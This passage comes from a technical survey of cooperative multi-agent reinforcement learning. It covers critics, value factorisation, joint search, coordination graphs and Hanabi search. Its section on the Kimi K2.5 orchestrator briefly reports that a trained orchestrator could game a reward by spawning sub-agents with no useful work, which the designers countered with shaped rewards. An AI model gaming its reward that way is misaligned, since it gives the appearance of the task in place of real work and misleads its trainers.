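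$$E\left[\min\left(\rho_i\hat{A},\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the new probability of the node's action divided by its probability when the node took it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in one update. The advantage estimate $\hat{A}$ sums the temporal-difference errors $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ from the current step onwards, giving later ones less weight. All the nodes use the same $\hat{A}$, so it doesn't distinguish a correct node from a wrong one. The ten-node example has only one state, so $V$ is a single number, the team's average reward. An independent learner can estimate that number just as well.

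A critic that knows the value of every joint action doesn't steer the climbing game's agents to the payoff of 11, because once converged it gives them the same gradient on average as converged decentralised critics. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove this equivalence in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At convergence, the decentralised value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ is the average of $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ over everything the teammates may have seen and done. Since $\nabla\log\pi_i$ doesn't depend on the teammates, the expected gradient is the same whether the critic takes this average beforehand or the updates do so over many rounds.

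When the row agent in the climbing game plays a, the centralised critic correctly returns 11, −30 or 0, depending on the partner's action. If the partner acts at random, the updates still favour c on average, because the −30 outweighs the 11. Lyu and colleagues ran 50 trials with each kind of critic, and both kinds led the agents to (c, c), with a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found (a, a). In another task, two agents had to push a heavy box together, for a reward of 10 at a near target or 100 at a far one. Agents with either kind of critic chose the near target.

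### The noise moves from the critic to the policy

Lyu and colleagues also prove that a converged centralised critic makes the gradient at least as noisy as a converged decentralised one. They illustrate this with a breakfast game in which cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the drinks agent chooses at random, a centralised critic scores cereal as 3 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest. A decentralised critic scores it as 1.5 every time. Both methods learn to choose cereal, but the decentralised critic gives steadier updates.

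The decentralised critic needs more samples to estimate that 1.5, because it receives rewards of 3 and 0 for the same action and its input doesn't distinguish the two cases. Its estimate also goes out of date whenever the drinks agent changes its policy. The centralised critic needs only a few samples to learn that cereal with milk is worth 3, and that value stays correct whatever the drinks agent does. Using the centralised critic therefore avoids the lag, but makes the policy updates vary with what the teammates do.

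In most of Lyu and colleagues' tasks, agents performed similarly with either type of critic. The clearest differences favoured decentralised critics. In one task, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Listening gives them noisy information about where the treasure is. They receive 20 if both open the treasure door and −100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and always opened the same agreed door at once. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which kept the policies changing and made it too risky to wait and then act together. Centralised critics also fell behind in a pursuit task when the grid grew from 4-by-4 to 12-by-12, because a teammate may have seen a wider variety of things on a larger grid.

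These results concern critics that receive the nodes' histories, but many methods give the critic the true state instead. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove that this can bias the gradient by an unbounded amount when the nodes can't observe the whole state. In the tiger task, the state contains the tiger's position but not what the agents have heard, so a critic that receives only the state must assign listening the same value whether or not the agents already know where the tiger is. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both histories and state, which removes the bias but can make the gradient even noisier. They found that popular benchmarks rarely expose the problem, because they hide little of the state from the agents. Where no simulator is available, they recommend decentralised critics as the default.

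### When more information reduces the noise

The 2021 theorem assumes that the critic's value directly weights the update. PPO instead subtracts the critic's prediction from a return estimated from actual rewards. Those rewards already contain the noise that teammates cause, and a better-informed prediction can remove some of it.

McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, work out when this helps. In their setting, the learning agents join teammates that they don't control and haven't met before. One critic sees only the learning agents' histories, and the other also sees the teammates' histories. Both give unbiased advantage estimates if they are accurate. Let $Q$ be the value of the action the learners took and $V$ the better-informed critic's prediction before they took it. Both vary with the teammates' histories, with standard deviations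 $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$. If the two methods' return estimates are equally noisy, the extra information lowers the variance when

$$\text{Corr}(Q,V)>\frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

So $V$ has to rise and fall with $Q$ and mustn't swing much more widely.

In their example, two learners join four teammates, and the team receives 1 if all six play the same number and 0 otherwise. With equal probability, the teammates either each play 0 in 90% of rounds or each play 1 in 75% of rounds. Suppose the learners both play 0 in 80% of rounds and both play 1 in the rest. Teammates that mostly play 0 then raise the expected reward of both the learners' policy and action 0, so seeing the teammates' histories cuts the variance of the advantage estimate for action 0 from 0.221 to 0.124.

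If the learners play 0 in only 20% of rounds, the same information raises the variance to about 0.265. Teammates that mostly play 0 are now bad for the learners' usual policy but good for the action 0, so subtracting the prediction increases the spread. McAlinden and colleagues suspect that the extra information usually helps on average, because it helps most with the actions a policy takes often, but they have not proved it. In their experiments, the better-informed critics matched or outperformed the others in every game, though some of the gains were not statistically significant.

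### Adding up or mixing per-node values

Value factorisation builds the maximisation into the network. Each node $i$ has its own value $Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is its history, and a formula combines these into a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Training adjusts all the parts together so that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ fits the shared rewards. After training, each node uses its own $Q_i$ to pick the action with the highest value.

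Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add the values up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(\tau_i,a_i).$$

QMIX allows any combination that never falls when one node's value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

The mixing function $f_s$ is a small network with non-negative weights. Another network produces these weights from the full state, so the mixture can change with the state.

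The nodes can act alone only if their separate choices add up to the team's best choice:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q_{\text{tot}}=\left(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1,\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n\right).$$

In *QTRAN*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) call this the individual-global-max condition. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) gives a short proof that a monotonic mixture guarantees it. If the nodes switch one at a time from any joint action to their own highest-valued actions, no switch can lower $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so the last joint action is at least as good as the first. Ten nodes with three settings each can therefore find the maximum of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ over 59,049 joint actions using only 30 values and ten separate choices. Training uses the same shortcut to compute its targets, which have the form $r+\gamma\max Q_{\text{tot}}$.

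When the reward counts the errors, VDN removes the noise from teammates almost completely. If each node's value is 0 for the right setting and $-1/n$ for the wrong one, the sum of the values equals the reward, and the fit attributes each error to the node that made it. The all-or-nothing penalty is monotonic in the nodes' values but is not their sum. If each node's value is 0 for right and −1 for wrong, the reward equals the lowest of the ten values, so QMIX can represent the two-setting version of the ten-node example. The team still has to reach its first success by chance.

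### Why a monotonic mixture can't represent a penalty for acting alone

A monotonic mixture requires each node to rank its actions the same way whatever its teammates do, but the safe setting makes the correct ranking depend on them. A node does better with the right setting than with the safe one if the other nine nodes all choose correctly, but it does better with the safe setting if one of them is wrong and none plays safe.

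Son and colleagues' payoff table shows the conflict with two nodes and three actions. Both nodes receive 8 if both play a, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. To give (a, a) a higher value than (b, a), QMIX must rate the row node's action a above b. But then $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for (a, b) can't be lower than for (b, b), when the true rewards are −12 and 0. The table has one cell in which both nodes play a, four in which only one does, and four in which neither does. Several ways to fit it are:

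| | Both play a | Only one plays a | Neither plays a |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| Best-fitting sum (VDN) | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| QMIX's usual fit | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Another monotonic fit | 8 | −6 | −6 |

If the data cover all nine joint actions equally, the best-fitting sum ranks a node's actions by their average value against a random partner. VDN then suffers from relative overgeneralization just as independent learners do, although it trains on the whole team's data.

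*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the fit in the third row as the best a monotonic mixture can do, arguing that a mixture that got the 8 right would make larger errors elsewhere. The arithmetic for the paper's own table doesn't support this. The third row misses one cell by 20, a squared error of 400. The fourth row misses eight cells by 6 each, a total squared error of 288, and leads both nodes to play a.

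QMIX fails on this table in practice because its data don't cover the joint actions equally. The nodes mostly take the actions they currently prefer, so those actions count for more in the fit. Once each node plays action *a* less than 31% of the time, the fit with the smallest error no longer favours *a* for both nodes. Under random play, each node starts out playing *a* 33% of the time, and *a* has the lowest average from the start.

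Rashid and colleagues' explanation does hold in larger teams. The ten-node example with the safe setting has 59,049 joint actions, counted equally here. A monotonic mixture in which every node prefers the safe setting can match every reward except the single 0, which it estimates as −0.5, so its total squared error is 0.25. If even one node rated the right setting above the safe one, the error would be at least 63, because the mixture would have to give inaccurate values to hundreds of joint actions in which that node is right and a teammate is wrong.

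### Weighted QMIX

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to make errors on less promising joint actions count for less. They train an additional network, $\hat{Q}^*$, that estimates the value of each joint action without any monotonic constraint, and fit the mixture to it by minimising

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}}w(\mathbf{a})\left(\hat{Q}^*(s,\mathbf{a})-Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a})\right)^2.$$

In one version, the weight $w$ is 1 for the best joint action and a small number $\alpha$ for the rest. Finding the best joint action requires searching them all, so in practice the method approximates this rule. The other version gives weight 1 to joint actions that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ currently underestimates and $\alpha$ to those it overestimates. These two weights resemble hysteretic learning's two learning rates, but they apply to joint values, which already average over the environment's randomness.

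With $\alpha=0.1$, the fit in the fourth row of the table has a weighted error of 28.8. Every fit in which a node prefers b or c to a has a larger error, so the nodes learn to play a. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$, the weighted mixture is highest at the best joint action.

That highest value can be a tie, however, and then the nodes may still choose wrongly. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a payoff table where the nodes don't stay at the best joint action for any $\alpha$. An even smaller table shows how this happens:

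| Row node's action | Column node plays a | Column node plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | −100 |
| b | 5 | 5 |

The mixture can make $b$ the row node's preferred action by raising the value of $(b, a)$ from 5 to about 8, which adds at most $9\alpha$ to the loss. To make $a$ the preferred action, it would have to give $(a, b)$ and $(b, b)$ the same value, although their rewards are −100 and 5. That would add about $5{,}500\alpha$. Both amounts are proportional to $\alpha$, so reducing it doesn't help. The mixture ends up with $(a, a)$ and $(b, a)$ tied for the highest value, but the row node's own values favour $b$, so the team receives 5.

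The method also depends on $\hat{Q}^*$ having been trained on the good joint actions. Weighted QMIX was among the methods that failed on the hunting task with 16 predators. Shi and colleagues also ran an easier version, in which a successful attack needs only two of the eight predators and a lone attack is penalised by 2. Weighted QMIX solved it, but plain QMIX did not. QPLEX, a more elaborate network without QMIX's limit on the joint values, also failed. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to random exploration, which isn't guaranteed to produce enough successful attacks in a reasonable time, however flexible the network.

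### QTRAN

QTRAN keeps VDN's simple sum but no longer requires it to match the reward everywhere. Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ be the joint action that the nodes' own values currently favour. Son and colleagues prove that the nodes' choices are the team's best if

$$\sum_i Q_i(a_i)+V-Q(\mathbf{a})\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if }\mathbf{a}=\bar{\mathbf{a}}\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The offset $V$ corrects for what the nodes can't observe, and is zero if they observe everything. The sum has to be correct only for the joint action the nodes choose. For any other joint action, it can be too high but not too low.

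In Son and colleagues' payoff table, each node could assign a value of 4 to action a and 0 to the other actions. The sum is then 8 if both play a, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does. The 4 is far above the true −12, but this is harmless because it is still below 8. If the nodes favour b instead, the condition requires the sum for (b, b) to equal 0 and the sum for (a, a) to be at least 8. These requirements can't both be met while b is the favourite, so training pushes the nodes towards a. The condition can also be met for the table on which weighted QMIX fails, for example with values of 8 and 6 for the row node's actions and 0 and −1 for the column node's.

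QTRAN applies the condition by training three networks, one each for the nodes' own values, the joint values and the offset. It can penalise violations only among the joint actions it samples. Son and colleagues found that QTRAN solved the payoff table and outperformed VDN and QMIX at hunting, by a larger margin when the penalties were harsher. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that the proofs show that the nodes' choices are consistent with the team value, but not that QTRAN can represent every team value for which such choices exist. More recent methods often outperform QTRAN.

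### Removing the constraint

Researchers still build on QMIX. *SACHI* (2026), for example, uses it to combine values from agents that share information through a graph network. But *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that QMIX's monotonicity constraint often prevents the team value from fitting its training targets.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes the monotonicity constraint by letting QMIX's mixing weights be negative, and keeps the rest of the design. An unrestricted mixture could fit every reward perfectly while the nodes' own values were still highest for the wrong actions. This didn't happen in a table like Son and colleagues' with 12 in place of 8. The network reproduced all nine rewards, and the nodes valued a at about 8 and the other actions at about −4. Ordinary QMIX gave (a, a)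 a value of −12. In another game, both nodes receive 12 if both play a, 10 if either plays c, and 0 otherwise. QMIX learned to play c, and the unrestricted version learned to play a.

Hu and colleagues offer a proof to explain this, but it can't be right. They argue that if the nodes mostly take their preferred actions, a perfect fit with the wrong preferences is unstable, like a ball balanced on a saddle, and training will move away from it. But the loss they analyse is a weighted average of squared errors, which is never below zero. A perfect fit has a loss of zero, so no change can lower it, whatever the nodes prefer. The experiments are evidence that training tends not to arrive at such fits, but the reason remains unexplained.

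Without the constraint, the nodes' separate choices no longer maximise the team value during training. Hu and colleagues therefore compute the training targets from the next actions the team actually took. For StarCraft and simulated football, they also added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The method outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on these tasks, but some of the gain may come from the bonus. More exploration helped the unrestricted version but not ordinary QMIX.

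### Improving the joint action in rounds

Tao and colleagues keep the monotonic mixture but change the target it is fitted to. They call a joint action stable if training keeps it once the nodes favour it. By their analysis, QPLEX has several suboptimal stable joint actions, so the result depends on where training starts. ResQ, which adds a correction term to a monotonic mixture, can lose the best joint action after finding it.

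Their method, MRVF, looks for a better joint action in several rounds. It learns unrestricted joint values $\hat{Q}$ and fits a monotonic mixture to them in the first round. If the nodes choose $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ in one round, the next round's mixture has to fit

$$\max\left\{\hat{Q}(\mathbf{a})-\hat{Q}(\bar{\mathbf{a}}),\;0\right\}.$$

Every joint action that is no better than the last choice now counts as 0, including those with large penalties. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the following payoffs:

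| Row node's action | Column node plays a | Column node plays b | Column node plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| b | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| c | −12 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the first round leads to (c, c), worth 5. In the second round, (a, a) has a target of 3 and every other joint action has a target of 0. The penalties that made action a look dangerous are gone, and a monotonic mixture can fit the new table exactly. In the third round every target is 0, so no improvement is left and the method returns to (a, a).

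Tao and colleagues prove that, with ideal fitting, every round improves the joint action until it reaches the best one. But the nodes can no longer act entirely alone, because each needs the previous round's joint action and the joint value network determines when to stop. The method therefore suits nodes that can communicate while they act.

In a hunting task with eight predators, all the methods did well when there was no penalty for attacking alone. With a penalty of 5, the older methods learned to avoid attacking and scored about zero, while MRVF still learned to hunt. Tao and colleagues also generated random games in which only a few joint actions give a positive reward and a single deviation brings a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, MRVF always found the best joint action, while QMIX got little more than the smallest positive reward. With five agents, MRVF usually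 found the best joint action, and the other methods rarely earned a positive reward. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions give a positive reward. MRVF still did better than the other methods, but it often failed to find these rewards because they were so rare.

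## Searching over joint actions and policies

A search over joint actions treats the ten nodes' settings as a single choice. It tries a combination, observes the reward, and keeps or rejects the whole combination. If node 10's setting is wrong and the other nine are right, the search rejects only that combination. No node keeps an estimate of its own action's value, so one node's error can't lower another's estimate.

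Such a search also avoids the errors that averaging can cause. The climbing game has nine joint actions, and a search that tries each of them once finds the one that earns 11 and keeps it, because each −30 lowers the value of only the joint action that produced it.

Search time depends on the reward. With two settings per node and the all-or-nothing penalty, trying the 1,024 joint actions without repetition takes 512.5 trials on average. If the reward gives the number of errors, switching one node at a time and undoing any switch that adds an error takes at most 11 trials.

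This procedure fails under the all-or-nothing penalty because switching one node nearly always leaves the reward at −1. Search corrects misleading averages, but it can't supply information missing from the reward. Bagnell and Ng's lower limit on the number of trials also applies to search.

The search also has to change enough nodes at once. If it changes one node at a time, it can get stuck at the same equilibria as independent learners, such as all ten nodes playing safe. With the safe setting, trying all 59,049 joint actions in random order avoids this but takes 29,525 trials on average to find the best one.

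When rewards are random, a search over joint actions has to try each one repeatedly. In the partly random climbing game, two agents who both choose a always receive 11, while two who both choose b receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 7. A search that tries each pair of actions once picks b over a half the time. With ten trials per pair it makes this mistake 5.5% of the time, and with twenty, 0.6%.

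### Accepting or rejecting a joint move

Search and per-node learning can work together. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, let the nodes' learners propose joint actions and a test on the team's reward decide whether to adopt them. Each step goes like this:

1. Every node gives 75% of the probability to its current action and divides the rest equally among its other actions.
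2. It multiplies these probabilities by weights from its own learner, which favour actions with high recent payoffs, and rescales them to add up to 1.
3. All the nodes draw their actions at the same time.
4. If the new joint action scores better than the current one, the team adopts it. If it scores worse by $\Delta$, the team adopts it only with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/T})$, where $T$ is a temperature.

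Without step 2, this is simulated annealing. At a temperature of 0.1, a team with a reward of −0.5 would accept a move to −1 about once in 150 proposals. If the current and proposed rewards are both −1, the team accepts the move half the time, so under the all-or-nothing penalty the search moves at random until it happens to succeed.

Teammates' errors can still mislead a node's learner, but the team can now reject the poor proposal that results. Lawson and Wolpert included the test in their circuit experiments because the total error can rise after all the agents make moves that looked good individually.

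Wolpert and colleagues tested the method on a packing problem in which 20 nodes each choose a bin for one item and the team tries to use as few bins as possible. These are the average numbers of bins in use after 200 steps:

| How the nodes propose moves | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the shared reward | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Learning from difference rewards | 3.52 | 3.32 |
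| Random changes (simulated annealing) | – | 6.00 |

The test made no difference to the shared-reward learners, and the small gain with difference rewards was within the margin of error. The quality of the proposals mattered much more. Random changes beat the shared-reward learners, although Wolpert and colleagues attribute this to the extra tuning that annealing received.

In Lawson and Wolpert's larger circuits, difference rewards and the test together programmed more than a fifth of the multipliers with no errors in the 48 output bits, while annealing never produced an error-free multiplier. For simple logic gates, annealing was good enough and finished in minutes instead of hours.

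The test needs a fair comparison between two joint actions. A set of control voltages can be restored exactly, but traffic changes from hour to hour, so a city that tries new signal timings may accept them only because fewer cars were on the road during the trial.

### Selecting whole teams

Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete joint policies. It scores each team as a unit, copies the best teams with small random changes, and discards the rest, so each node's policy is selected together with its teammates' policies. Cooperative coevolution instead evaluates a node's policy with many different partners, which can lead to relative overgeneralization. If evolutionary search always keeps its best team unchanged, it can't lose the best solution it has found, at least when rewards aren't random.

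*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that genetic algorithms and simulated annealing can be viewed as groups of agents that move at random. Evolution therefore needs many evaluations, and in the ten-node example with the all-or-nothing penalty, it has no basis for selecting one team over another until one succeeds.

The cross-entropy method keeps probabilities for each node's settings instead of a population. It draws a batch of joint actions, selects the best few, and sets each node's probabilities to the frequencies of its settings among them. Suppose it draws 100 joint actions in the two-setting example and keeps the best ten. If the reward counts the errors, the selected joint actions have about 7.7 of 10 settings right on average, so a node's probability of being right rises from 50% to about 77% in one round. Under the all-or-nothing penalty, 91%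 of first batches contain no success, and the choice of ten from such a batch is arbitrary.

The safe setting exposes a weakness in this method. If nodes choose among the three settings at random, 98% of joint actions contain at least one safe node and earn −0.5. The best ten in a batch are then almost always joint actions with a safe node, which slightly raises the probability of playing safe. Even if one of the ten is the correct joint action, each node's probability of choosing correctly rises only from 33% to about 40%, and the next batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing the correct joint action again. The method scores whole joint actions but keeps only separate probabilities for each node, so the designer has to store the best joint action separately to avoid losing it.

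### Exploring together

A team can also keep its per-node learners and coordinate only the exploration. If the two-setting team is stuck with two wrong nodes and each node explores independently 1% of the time, the team escapes about once in 11,000 rounds. If a shared signal instead tells a randomly chosen pair to switch in 10% of rounds, the right pair out of the 45 possible switches about once in 450 rounds, with roughly the same amount of disruption.

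*Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration* (Chung, 2022) applies the idea inside a neural network by treating each unit as an agent that learns from a shared reward. Chung illustrates the problem using a town where 99 people each toss a coin to choose between two unknown candidates for mayor. One person's vote decides the result only if the other 98 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. A voter who backed the loser and then sees the economy decline learns to vote for the winner, even though the winner was in office during the decline. If voters first see how the others intend to vote and follow the majority, most of them connect the decline with the candidate who governed.

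In Chung's network, the units in a layer influence one another through learned connections. They start with independent on-off choices, then revise them for 25 rounds before the layer passes on its output. The test task has 20 input bits. Four of them select one of the other 16, and the network receives +1 for reporting the selected bit correctly and −1 otherwise. With 64 units, coordinated exploration led to faster learning than either independent exploration or a common method that sends approximate gradients back through the network.

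Sampling the layer took 25 times as much computation, and the strength of the connections needed careful tuning. When it was too high, the units responded to each other instead of the input. The connections also learn from the shared reward, so they would not help in the ten-node example before the first success.

### Coordination graphs

A search becomes much cheaper if the team's value is a sum of parts that each involve only a few nodes. A coordination graph has a link between every two nodes whose actions matter in combination. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, train neural networks to estimate a value for each node's action and a payoff for each linked pair:

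$$Q(\mathbf{a})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(a_i)+\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j),$$

where $E$ is the set of links. Without any links, this is value decomposition as in VDN.

The nodes find a joint action with a high value by passing messages. Leaving out the scaling constants, node $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ this number for each action $a_j$ that $j$ might take:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j)=\max_{a_i}\Bigl\{f_i(a_i)+f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)+\sum_{k\neq j}\mu_{ki}(a_i)\Bigr\}.$$

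The sum runs over $i$'s neighbours other than $j$. In a graph without loops, the message is the best total that $i$'s side of the graph can achieve if $j$ takes that action. After several rounds, each node picks the action with the highest sum of its own value and its incoming messages.

One link can represent Son and colleagues' payoff table exactly, including the −12 for playing a alone. The row node's message is 8 for a and 0 for b and c, so the column node plays a. The message contains the best payoff for each action instead of the average, so the −12 has no effect.

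The work of choosing a joint action grows in proportion to $k\,m\,(n+m)\,|E|$ for $k$ rounds of messages among $n$ nodes with $m$ actions each and $|E|$ linked pairs. Eight nodes with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions. With all 28 pairs linked and eight rounds of messages, the formula gives about 19,000. Böhmer and colleagues report that, in hunting tasks that penalise a lone attack, only their method solved the harder versions among those tested. It also outperformed QMIX on some StarCraft maps.

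Pairwise payoffs can't represent every penalty. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Action-Graph Policies* with a team that receives a reward of 1 if an even number of nodes act and 0 otherwise. With three nodes, knowing any two nodes' actions doesn't help predict the reward unless the third is known too, so the best pairwise fit to all eight joint actions is 1/2 everywhere.

The ten-node example with the safe setting has the same problem. If the data cover all joint actions equally, the estimated reward for ten right nodes under the best fit with all 45 pairs is −0.65, although the true reward is 0. The highest estimate, −0.48, is for joint actions with four safe nodes and six right ones, so a perfect search of these estimates would choose the wrong joint action. Payoffs for larger groups would help, but one that covers all ten nodes needs 59,049 entries, as many as the full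 table.

The messages are guaranteed to settle only if the graph has no loops. Finding the best joint action is NP-hard for general graphs, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In practice, researchers stop the message passing early. According to *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021), earlier work usually allowed fewer than ten rounds.

The nodes also have to exchange messages every time they act. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) calls this impractical for most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth, and tries to learn graphs with fewer links.

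### Searching over joint policies

When nodes receive different observations, they need policies that work together, because each node must choose an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. Suppose a node has two actions and gets one of two observations between steps. Over five steps it can face 31 histories, so it has 2<sup>31</sup>, or about 2 billion, possible policies. Two such nodes have about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> joint policies.

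Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best decentralised joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two nodes. So no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the size of its description. This is a worst-case result, and many real problems have structure that makes them easier.

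A practical search therefore starts from existing policies and improves them. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, change several players' policies together, because changing one at a time can leave the team stuck with a poor convention. If everyone speaks one language, for example, a single person gains nothing by switching to a better one.

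Their method calculates the effect of a joint change without evaluating the whole game again. For each point $h$ in the game, it computes

$$\rho(h)=\pi'(h)\Bigl[\sum_a \sigma'(a\mid h)\,v(h,a)-v(h)\Bigr],$$

where $\pi'(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$ under the new policies $\sigma'$, and $v$ is the value under the old ones. This is zero wherever the policy stays the same. Added up over the points where it changes, it gives exactly the change in the team's expected reward.

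The climbing game shows why the sum matters. Suppose both agents play b for 7 and the search considers switching both to a. If we write the game as two moves, with the column agent unable to see the row agent's choice, the row agent's switch contributes −30 − 7 = −37 and the column agent's switch contributes 11 − (−30) = +41. The total is +4, so the search accepts the joint change. A search that changed one agent at a time would have rejected the first switch because it lowers the payoff by 37.

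The method computes the old values once and reuses them for every candidate. In one bidding game, an iteration took about 20 seconds, compared with 260 for evaluating each candidate from scratch. The search adopts a change only if the total is positive, so it never makes the team worse in games small enough to list in full.

Tian and colleagues tested joint search on a game in which one player sees a number from 0 to 127 and sends seven yes-or-no signals, and the other has to guess the number from them. A standard game-solving algorithm reached an average success rate of 85%, and joint search raised this to 100%. An ordinary policy-gradient method with a critic reached 2%. Joint search can still get stuck at a suboptimal policy. In a miniature version of the card game Hanabi, it stopped at an average of 9.5 out of 10. When it estimated each change from a single random sample, the noise helped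 it escape, and its best policies scored 10.

Bridge is far too large to list in full, so Tian and colleagues sampled possible deals and searched three bids ahead, covering a player, an opponent and the player's partner. They used these searches in a small share of training games. The score is in international match points (IMPs) per deal, where a lead of 0.1 counts as significant in computer bridge:

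| Further training | Average lead over ten other trained programs |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.27 |
| Search over one player's bids | 0.37 |
| Joint search in 1% of games | 0.47 |
| Joint search in 5% of games | 0.66 |
| Joint search in 10% of games | 0.39 |

The margins of error are about 0.11 to 0.13, so the 5% setting is the only one where joint search was clearly better than searching one player's bids. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop at 10% to overfitting. Their final program beat WBridge5, a former computer world champion, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals. The match covered only the bidding, and a solver that could see all the cards worked out the result of the play. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this was slightly unfair to WBridge5.

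### Search during play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to build up stacks of cards for a maximum score of 25, but they can't see their own hands. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, improve an agreed policy, called a blueprint, while the game is under way. Their method is known as SPARTA. In its simpler form, only one player searches:

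1. The player works out how likely each possible hand is, given what everyone has done so far.
2. For each move it could make, it simulates the rest of the game many times, with everyone following the blueprint afterwards.
3. It makes the move with the highest average score.

As in C3, the comparison comes from running continuations instead of a critic. Facebook AI (2019) describes the first step as the hardest part of search in Hanabi. The searcher can predict its teammates' moves because they stick to the blueprint. It can also always choose the blueprint's own move, and Lerer and colleagues prove that search lowers the expected score by at most a bounded approximation error.

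A trained two-player policy reached 24.61 with search, compared with a previous best of 24.08. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists scores between 24.83 and 24.96 for teams of three to five players using a rule-based program with SPARTA added.

Changing only one player's move keeps the search small. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that this search takes four seconds per move with about 20 possible actions. Planning one move for each of two players would mean searching about 20<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup>, joint policies. The paper's alternative, RL Search, adjusts the policy through further learning during the game and can do this for both players. Its best two-player score was 24.62, almost the same as SPARTA's, because the blueprint left so little to improve. In a harder version with only two hints, joint search had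 a significant advantage.

### Changing one part while the rest stands still

Freezing the teammates during training gives the learner the same advantage as SPARTA's fixed blueprint. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a language-model system in which an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations from its environment.

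The Kimi team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, ambiguous credit and unstable training. A final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents failed, or wrong even if some did their jobs. Freezing the sub-agents prevents misassigned rewards from changing them, and the orchestrator no longer has to adapt to sub-agents that change during training.

The orchestrator could still settle on the safe choice of doing all the work itself, which the team calls "serial collapse". To prevent this, they add a reward for creating sub-agents. They also reward completed subtasks, because otherwise the orchestrator could collect the first reward by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Both extra rewards shrink to zero during training, so by the end the policy is optimized only for the task.

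Compared with a single agent, the trained system raised a combined measure of precision and recall on broad search tasks from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the time needed by a factor of up to 4.5. This shows that the division of labour works, but not that freezing the sub-agents works better than training them too.

Freezing one side can prevent improvements that require both to change. In the climbing game, agents that take turns learning stay at (b, b), which is worth 7, because each agent's best reply to b is b. Similarly, an orchestrator won't learn to give shorter instructions if its frozen sub-agents misunderstand them, even if they could all learn a better shorthand together. The orchestrator can get around some of these limits by wording its requests differently, but it can't teach the sub-agents a new skill.

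### Coordinating at run time

Agents that can communicate while they act don't have to rely on policies that happen to fit together. In *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents revise a proposed joint action in a fixed order before carrying it out, and each takes into account the random inputs of certain others. In one test, pairs of agents steer a particle, each controlling one direction. Negotiation scored 4.76, while the other methods scored zero or less because their agents had learned to avoid a target that penalized them when only one arrived. Sheng and colleagues also prove that their procedure converges to the best joint policy, though their practical version replaces the exact steps with neural networks.

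Action-graph policies let the nodes choose simultaneously after a shared computation. The graph has one point for every action of every node, so for ten nodes with three settings each, it has 30 points. A neural network passes information among all the points and gives each node a summary of how its options relate to those of its teammates. The node then chooses an action based on its own observation and this summary.

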